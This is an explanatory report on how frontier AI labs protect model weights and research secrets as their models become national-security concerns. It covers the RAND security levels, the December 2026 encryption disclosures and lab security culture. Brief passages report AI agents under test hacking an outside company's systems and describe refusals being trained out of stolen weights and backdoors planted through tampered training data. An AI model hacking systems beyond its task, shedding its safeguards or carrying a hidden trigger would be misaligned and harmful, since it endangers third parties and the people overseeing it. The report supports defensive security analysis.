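# Pressure on AI labs to strengthen security and safety as their models come to matter for national security

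## Why governments treat frontier AI models as a security matter

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. The two mentioned most often in this report are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. During 2026 their most capable models became able to carry out long attacks on computer networks and to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Intelligence agencies do both kinds of work in secret and with large staffs. If a private company has a model that can do some of this work, a rival state would want to steal it, so governments have begun to care who works at AI labs and who can log in to their systems.

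A lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are stored in a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards, because the filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers and a thief can train away the model's refusals. A lab also has algorithmic secrets, the methods and research findings that let it train a better model. These are in code and documents, but employees also remember them, so securing computers isn't enough to protect them.

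Security and safety are different, though outsiders often use the words interchangeably. Security means protecting systems and information from people who should not have them. Safety concerns how the model behaves and whether anyone has tested that properly. A lab can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a model that reliably refuses to write attack code is no longer safe once someone copies it from a poorly guarded server. Both can also fail at once, as they did in 2026 when models under test broke into outside companies' systems.

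### Five ways to lose control of a model

Governments worry most about theft of a model's weights, because it is permanent. After a single successful theft, the developer cannot withdraw the copy, correct it or see what its new owner does with it. The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, since moving it out of a building's network takes time and creates activity they can detect. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists OpenAI's own defences, including "egress controls", which limit what data may leave a network. How strong such defences need to be depends on the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers on a scale from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states.

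Leaked research is harder to stop. A finding that took a lab a year may fit on two pages or be explained in a conversation, and a competitor with its own computers can use it in every model it trains afterward. The work on encryption in late 2026 added a new kind of dangerous secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* included a warning that thieves might take any code-breaking methods the labs discover. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) appear to agree. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, they wrote that they had restricted access to such findings and were not publishing their methods.

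Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to copy part of its ability. A competitor opens accounts, sends the model a great many questions, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can do this without breaking into the developer's servers or obtaining the weights. The copy is partial because it picks up only the skills that the questions drew out, and it may not pick up the original model's refusals. Securing the stored weights does not prevent distillation, so the developer has to detect the pattern in what looks like ordinary customer traffic.

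Another harm is the misuse of authorised access. Security staff define an insider as an employee or contractor whose authorised access could be used, knowingly or not, to cause harm. This includes an engineer who sells documents and an engineer whose laptop an attacker has secretly taken over. Both are hard to catch because the activity looks like normal work. Any of the other harms can also come through an insider.

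Someone who tampers with a model's training data, training code or weights might plant a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one defence contractor, for whom it leaves a small flaw that an attacker knows how to use. No file would be missing, and ordinary tests would probably not include the condition that triggers the behaviour. A government that uses AI models in its own work therefore has reason to fear tampering even if it doesn't much care about a lab's trade secrets.

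### What the models can do to computer networks

Intelligence agencies are concerned about frontier AI models because the models can do more than write emails. The evidence for this built up within about a year.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver has to break into a deliberately weakened program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company said it would now plan as though each new model could reach the level it calls "High" in cybersecurity. It defined a High model as one that can develop working "zero-day" remote exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

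Puzzles are a weak guide to real attacks because each one is solved separately. A real intruder has to get in, find passwords, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network with a 32-step attack to test whether AI models can do all of this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026.

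In a long attack, modest gains in reliability at each step greatly increase a model's chance of finishing. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the steps are independent and it can't retry, it completes all 32 steps about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them about 72% of the time. Real models can retry, which helps them further. However, completing an attack on a practice network doesn't establish that a model would succeed against a well-defended target, such as a company with an alert security team.

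In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. It had never given a model that rating before. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own model against its own definitions, whereas the AISI result comes from a government tester with no product to sell. Still, a company has fairly little to gain commercially from declaring its product dangerous, and could lose some customers.

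Governments have a mixed interest in frontier AI models because the same skill can be used to find flaws to repair or to exploit. OpenAI has said that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. A state that wants flaws in its own hospitals and power grids repaired first will want the lab to build the model but won't want anyone else to get a copy.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

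The second case is stranger, partly because the central fact in it is still secret.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, or check that a message comes from its claimed sender. It relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone has publicly shown, infeasible to reverse on ordinary computers. The web mainly uses two kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, which is easy to compute. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem of the same general kind. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards body NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics. The move to these standards was already under way, at a pace set by guesses about when quantum computers would arrive.

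On 2 December 2026 the US government announced, in two texts that differ noticeably in tone, that discoveries by AI companies had given it a further reason to upgrade encryption quickly. One text came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects the government's classified systems. Chan (2026) reported in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* that the agency described the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

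The NSA signed the other text, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). The three confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Much of the rest of the statement concerns American leadership and partnership with industry.

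The texts don't strictly contradict each other. The NSA was addressing people who run classified systems, whose secrets may have to be kept for decades, so a message intercepted today and read in 2035 is a real loss. The joint statement was meant for everyone, and in it the agencies denied only a threat that is both immediate *and* widespread. Their wording doesn't rule out an attack on a handful of targets that is so expensive only a state could mount it, though nothing public shows that such an attack exists. Many readers came away confused. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described even cybersecurity experts as struggling to judge how severe the threat was.

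The NSA asked for fairly ordinary steps, such as making an inventory of public-key algorithms and dealing with equipment that nobody can patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Otto also pointed out that a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national-security purchases was due to take effect on 1 January, so the agency had a reason to issue guidance that month anyway. The agency told operators to remove several widely used methods but did not claim that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two accounts differ on the presidential order of June 2026 behind the wider effort. Otto reported that it moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin reported that it kept 2035 as the final date and set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

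Three days later the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They also said that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. Both companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their willingness to bear that expense suggests that they expected trouble.

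The findings that alarmed the NSA, which outsiders have not been able to examine, are separate from the research Anthropic published on 30 November, although the press confused the two for days. The published research concerns lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that outside cryptographers have examined this research and judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use.

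The government and the labs have not disclosed which algorithm is affected, how the attack works, what it would cost to run, or exactly when the labs found it. Soghoian collected the unconfirmed guesses then circulating. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that ordinary computers can run. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one such curve, was "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

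Cryptographers also call a system "broken" when someone finds an attack that beats the best known one, even if it is still impractical. The best publicly known general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. An attack that took 2<sup>110</sup> would need about 260,000 times fewer steps and would break the curve in this technical sense, but it would still be far beyond any existing computer. Outsiders can't tell whether the discovery is of this harmless sort. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a more worrying claim from the news site Axios, which her headline summarises. If the claim is accurate, the remaining obstacle is computing power, which rich states can buy. However, it is a press report of a private conversation, and it is hard to reconcile with the official assurances.

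A second government has offered some confirmation of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German press coverage. In the remarks quoted there, he did not say whether his staff had checked the mathematics or relied on what the labs and the Americans told them.

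The NSA privately asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. In the version HeadTopics carried, the agency wanted the labs to limit such work to small, defined teams in close contact with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

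Anthropic and OpenAI answered, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is sound if adversaries can make those discoveries with their own models. But if their quickest route is to steal a lab's model weights and repeat the research, or to steal the research notes, then continuing the research makes the lab a better target, and the time defenders have left depends on how well the lab protects its findings.

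### What is publicly known about theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. The events of December 2026 did not obviously change that. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "tightened security around our most capable models" and mentioned no theft. CBS News observed that AI companies had recently proved vulnerable to hacking, which does not amount to a report of stolen weights.

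It is debatable how reassuring this is, because a real theft might never become a confirmed public case. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A state that had a stolen model would have good reason to use it quietly, and a lab that discovered the theft might tell only the government, much as the labs did with the encryption findings. On the other hand, frontier weights are large and closely watched compared with most corporate data, and a widely shared stolen copy would be hard to hide. The record is therefore decent evidence that no frontier model has been stolen and shared openly, but much weaker evidence that no competent intelligence service has stolen one and kept it to itself.

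## The five-level scale for protecting model weights, and where the labs stand

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the five-level scale used in most public discussion of how well labs guard frontier models against theft. A lab at a given level, from SL1 to SL5, can probably hold off a certain class of attacker. The study covers only the copying of weights, partly because few people need to read the whole file, which makes it easier to protect than research. A lab could therefore reach a high level and still have its research stolen, or fail to notice that someone had tampered with a model.

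RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers first sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The classes apply to operations rather than organisations, since a large intelligence agency runs many routine operations a year (OC4) and puts its best people and tools on very few (OC5). A lab's safety from China, for example, therefore depends partly on how much China wants what the lab has.

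The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary computer security, such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. The rest include attacks through suppliers, entry to buildings, weaknesses specific to AI systems, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Experts estimated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. RAND interviewed 32 people for the study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the labs can't easily dismiss the scale as the work of outsiders.

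The scores largely determine which security level each defence is assigned to. For example, if a route scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, criminal gangs probably can't use it but a state can, so the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes follow this pattern, and a lab that prepares only for criminals has no reason to block them. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences with its experts, mainly so that a lab still has other defences if one fails.

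The result is organised expert opinion, and the experts agreed least about the levels that matter most for national security. Some thought the SL3 defences would hold off everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspected that its scores for states might be too low, because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Ratings on the scale are judgements, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same lab.

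### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives a selection of the defences that RAND adds at each one.

| Level | Attackers a lab should be able to stop | Some of the defences RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers trying targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
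| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
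| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly the security that any well-run company should have, and RAND's experts disagreed little about them. The main gap at SL2 is protection against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

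SL3 adds protection against insiders. A researcher at an SL3 lab can query the model or run an approved experiment through a restricted interface, but can't simply copy the weights. Sensitive requests need a second person's approval, and security staff monitor the logs. These measures also work against an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop.

RAND warns that money spent on software security does not make up for a weak door or for a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. So a lab can have several SL4 defences and still fall short of SL3 because of one gap.

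### From SL3 to SL5

A lab at SL3 can still work much as other technology companies do. At SL4 it has to stop relying on software for its most important defences, because RAND assumes that a state will have many zero-day exploits and some techniques that are years ahead of public knowledge. For example, an attacker who controls the machines that hold the weights can switch off a program that limits how fast data leaves them, but can't exceed the limit if the only connection out is physically incapable of carrying data faster. RAND wants hardware to enforce this limit at SL4, with specialised hardware for all the external interfaces to the weights.

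Another SL4 measure is confidential computing. A lab can encrypt weights on disk and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the decrypted weights exist only inside a protected part of the processor, where even the machine's administrator can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it was a sensible next step, but as of mid-2024 RAND considered it feasible soon rather than ready for production use.

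Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through interfaces that don't allow copying, and to limit direct or nearly direct access to a small group.

The independent layers are a hedge against all of this going wrong. Suppose each layer has a one-in-five chance of failing against a given attacker. If the failures are unrelated, the attacker gets past two layers in 4% of attempts, four layers in about one in 600, and eight layers in about one in 400,000. In practice, failures are often related. One corrupt administrator, for example, may be able to get past several layers. The real benefit is therefore much smaller than these figures suggest.

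At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The lab supervises everyone who enters, inspects devices rigorously, and either makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable sources. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

Customers reach a model over the internet, so the copy that serves them can't sit on a sealed network. RAND exempted production copies from complete isolation and recommended research on a specialised device to protect them, similar to the tamper-resistant hardware that companies already use to guard encryption keys. Until such a device exists, labs will find it hard to sell access to a model and also give it SL5 protection.

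### A draft standard for SL5

RAND described what SL5 should achieve but left much of the engineering open. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill in the details. It is a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but this doesn't mean either of them endorses the contents.

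The assumed attacker is a group of roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Against this attacker, a lab would do its research on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building, would hold the most sensitive models. Only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, so researchers couldn't try out new code there. AIs would run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on the data leaving each enclave, strict enough to keep the weights in even if the other defences fail.

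The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that handle its most sensitive intelligence. They would generally have no windows, and they would have shielding against stray radio signals and interlocking doors to stop one person from following another in. Wireless devices would stay outside, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Vetting those people is one of many controls, and according to the draft, a private company probably cannot do it well enough alone.

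Chips may take longest. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that run only authorised code, encrypt what they send to one another, and can block the host computer from accessing their memory. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of this, and that commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack. New features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them by 2029 has to influence chip makers' plans early.

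The supply-chain rules cover data as well as parts, because outside training text, like a counterfeit component, could carry a hidden attack. Incoming data would be held separately for automated screening, and people would review anything flagged. The draft acknowledges that the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary. It also leaves open whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. If none can, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, and training one model across several distant sites might become impractical.

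They name a lab close to fully automating its own AI research as a primary user of the design, because such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access. A model that only employees use doesn't need the internet, so keeping it internal avoids much of the commercial problem that RAND ran into. A lab that wanted to sell the same model would still have that problem.

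### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Some arithmetic shows why RAND and the task force both care about outgoing data. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular lab.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the lab stores each one in two bytes, making a 2-terabyte file. Copying the file out over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, so the copy might finish before anyone has looked at an alert. At 1 megabyte per second, it takes about 23 days.

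The slower connection would still let people use the model, because text takes up little space. One megabyte a second is roughly 170,000 words a second, enough to answer about 4,000 people at 40 words a second each. A lab with 400,000 people using the model at once would need a hundred times as much. If all of that text went through one connection, an attacker could send the weights out the same way in under six hours.

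These calculations partly explain a heated dispute among RAND's experts. Some thought output limits were incredibly useful and barely inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both sides could be right about different systems. A strict limit causes little inconvenience on a research model that a few thousand employees use, but it seriously constrains a public chatbot.

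Slowing a theft also helps only if someone notices it. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, much longer than the 23 days this transfer would take. To stretch the same transfer to five years, the lab would have to cut the limit to about 13 kilobytes a second, which is around 2,000 words a second, or enough for about 50 people at once. A limit this strict could plausibly work as a last line of defence around a small research group, while the looser one mainly gives the security team more time.

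The limit protects weights but not algorithmic secrets. A ten-page research note is about 30 kilobytes as plain text, so it gets through in less than three seconds even at the slowest of these speeds.

### Extending the scale to algorithmic secrets

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes of attacker to the methods and know-how behind better models. It defines five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, and lists 44 attack vectors.

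Such secrets can be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

Whether the attacker is an amateur or a state matters a great deal when protecting weights, but less when protecting secrets. The experts in this study rated human routes to secrets as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs (OC1), because so many of these routes depend on a weakness at the lab. For example, an engineer who says too much at a conference reveals secrets to everyone in earshot, and no technical control would have prevented it.

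The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole of anything important. ISL1 and ISL2 require only basic good practice. At ISL3 a lab formally classifies its data, separates its networks and runs an insider-threat programme, all of which a normal company could probably manage. ISL4 and ISL5 add shielded and isolated rooms, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to hamper research more than protecting weights does at the equivalent levels. Dozens of researchers have to discuss a method to improve it, so it is harder to lock up than a file of weights.

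The two scales are connected because someone who gets the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A lab that wants to protect its secrets must therefore protect its weights too, though it needn't aim for the same level on both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that pursues level 4 for weights but stays at level 2 for insights because it thinks attackers want the weights more. That might be reasonable if the lab's methods are already widely known, but it would be a poor choice for a lab with something like the encryption findings of December 2026, which aren't training methods, though they are probably just as easy to steal.

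### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate answer from either company. Daily Sabah's account does not say who made the assessments or what they inspected.

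The claim has become slightly stronger as it has been repeated. The summary at the top of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both labs below SL3, but the article's text puts them "at or below" it. The difference matters because a lab at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate, while a lab below it may not be able to.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave a harsher assessment. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as telling the Financial Times that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers well below what a lab needs against a state such as China. Her claim is more credible because she spoke on the record, but she may know the same assessments as the unnamed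 sources, in which case hers isn't separate evidence. She called for isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less employee access, which are much the same changes RAND lists for a lab to move from SL3 to SL5.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

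In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it designed its protections to stop most attackers who don't work for governments, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies. It said these protections did not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state attackers with novel techniques, and that defending against them would require more than it had yet achieved. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's post on ai.rud.is about the next edition, the company repeated both exclusions and added that no frontier developer currently meets the bar for defending against them.

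Anthropic counts any insider as "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, even if they have no special skill. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover disgruntled employees, so Anthropic's stated protections leave out some of the people an SL3 lab should be able to stop. This is consistent with a rating just below SL3. The gap is easy to miss because Anthropic calls its own tier ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which sounds like RAND's level but is different.

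Anthropic listed ten security controls in the February report. It had already described some of them when it introduced ASL-3, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve sensitive access. The ten controls span several of RAND's levels. Hardware login keys appear at SL2, approval by a second person at SL3, and strict blocking of unapproved software at SL4. Limits on outgoing data are also an SL4 measure, but RAND calls for hardware to enforce them. Anthropic describes network-level restrictions meant to make a large theft slower and easier to detect rather than impossible.

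Outsiders can't judge how well these controls work. In the August edition, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, as the blog ai.rud.is notes. The blog also describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at outside data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, but RAND expects an SL3 lab to make sure its suppliers' security matches its own, and here it seems not to have matched.

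The information about OpenAI is more second-hand. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of an earlier Financial Times report, cites company sources who said that OpenAI keeps much of its proprietary technology on computers cut off from the internet, requires fingerprint checks for some rooms, and lets nothing connect to the internet without specific approval. These are serious measures, and RAND's higher levels call for this kind of isolation. But the description came from inside the company, and it leaves unclear how OpenAI protects the copies of its models that serve customers.

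It is fairly well established that Anthropic falls short of SL4, because the company has said in effect that it can't stop the attackers for whom RAND designed that level. Anthropic might exaggerate its weakness to get government help, but it also has customers to reassure. The same conclusion about OpenAI depends on press reports, Rosen, and a general statement by a competitor that may not know much about OpenAI's defences. It is less certain how close either lab comes to SL3, and the December ratings cover the protection of weights, not of algorithmic secrets.

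Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. As labs close off cheaper ways of copying a model, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

### How much a thief would gain

The higher levels are expensive, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether stolen weights are worth that much. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these were about four months behind the best closed models. On that estimate, a state that waits four months gets a comparable model for free, without the risk of being caught stealing one. One writer, at ai.rud.is, goes further and considers the freely available GLM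 5.3 as capable as Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5.

This argument is good for models already on the market, but weaker for models that labs keep to themselves. Anthropic disclosed one of these, "Model 2", in August. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release.

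How far ahead Model 2 is depends on the measure. On one general capability index it led by 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. At face value, that would make the thief's gain about five months instead of four. thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have given an internal research model a full set of general skills. The gap was much bigger on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. However, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on that test, higher than Mythos 5, so small differences probably don't mean much. On this evidence, the unreleased model's lead is real but could be fairly small.

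An average gap can also differ from the gap in the one ability that matters. OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and it isn't publicly known whether any open-weight model could find them too. If open-weight models catch up on this skill in four months, keeping the weights safe gives defenders roughly that much time. The two companies gave themselves until mid-2027 to replace their own encryption, which may well be longer than that head start. The sceptic's figure implies a limit on what security can achieve, but a delay of a few months can still be worth paying for.

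A state might also steal more than once. With lasting access to a lab, it could take each new model as the lab finished it and keep up with the lab, while everyone relying on open-weight releases remained months behind. This lead over them would matter most if labs come to use their best models mainly for AI research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, because the state could then use a stolen model to help build a better one. That would take a lot of computing power, so a state without many advanced chips would gain much less.

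The four-month gap should widen if open-weight developers owe part of their progress to distilling closed models and the labs manage to block distillation. Closed models' weights would then be more valuable to a thief. Anthropic hasn't managed to block distillation yet. ai.rud.is quotes the August report as calling the company's distillation defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

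## Security culture inside the labs

Security culture is how people at a lab treat secrets and risks day to day, which can differ a good deal from its written policies. A lab could buy most of the defences on RAND's lists and still lose a training method because an engineer pasted it into a chat channel that the whole company reads. The term is vague enough that any company can claim to have a good security culture, but an assessor could make it more precise by checking who can read what, whether managers act on warnings, whether the security team can stop work, and whether staff can report their own mistakes without punishment.

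### What an assessor would check, and what improvement costs

Access is the easiest part of security culture to check, because computers keep lists of who has it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, recommends "least privilege", which means giving each person and program only the access that a task needs. A typical lab would have to split its shared code into separately locked parts and let permissions lapse when a project ends. The main drawback is that researchers would have to wait for access. If 1,000 researchers each lost two hours a week to access requests, the lab would lose the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers, or 5% of the total. Researchers would also duplicate some work, since they can't reuse a result they don't know about.

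The same limits have to apply to AI assistants, because an assistant that searches every document for any employee lets people get around their permissions. According to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026, prosecutors allege that the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

An assessor could check whether managers act on warnings by tracing what happened to a sample of old ones. To improve, a lab could name one person who must answer each warning by a fixed date, and send overdue ones to the board. Most warnings will be minor or wrong, so this will take up senior people's time, and it will occasionally delay a release. A lab also has to decide where to place its risk assessors. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for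 spreading them among the engineers, which is that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team and forgetting them. But a risk assessor who reports to the head of a product may hesitate to delay it.

The power to stop work is of little use unless security staff can use it over the objections of the executive whose deadline will slip. Stopping work leaves expensive chips idle and researchers waiting. OpenAI accepted some of this disruption in August 2026, when it paused certain frontier work until it had stricter controls in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to continue until the upgrade was finished, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

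OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that the company's new requirements slow releases. It adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a board committee. That wording leaves it unclear whose decision stands when the security team objects and a senior executive doesn't. Management also decided on the August pause after a public failure, so the pause is weak evidence that security staff could have stopped the same work beforehand.

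An employee who leaks a password is often the first to know. If they expect to lose their job, they may delay reporting it, which could give an attacker several extra days. A lab can promise not to punish staff who report mistakes promptly and honestly, except in cases of deliberate harm. This promise weakens deterrence somewhat, and a careless employee may stay longer than they should. Very little public evidence shows how AI labs handle such reports. Their treatment of staff who criticise security and outsiders who find flaws offers a rough indication.

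### Warnings from 2022 to 2024

Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. They took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing anonymous sources. According to Jackson's (2024) account of the story, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, executives told the whole staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They didn't tell law enforcement either, because they believed the hacker had no link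 to a foreign government.

OpenAI deserves some credit for telling its staff. Not telling law enforcement is harder to defend, because a company isn't well placed to work out whether an unknown hacker works for a state, and the FBI has more experience of doing so.

The hacker did not reach the systems that held OpenAI's training data, algorithms and customer records, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns*. OpenAI later told Reuters that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the entire company. Reuters also reported that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If both statements are right, OpenAI had put those details where every employee, and anyone who took over a single employee's account, could read them.

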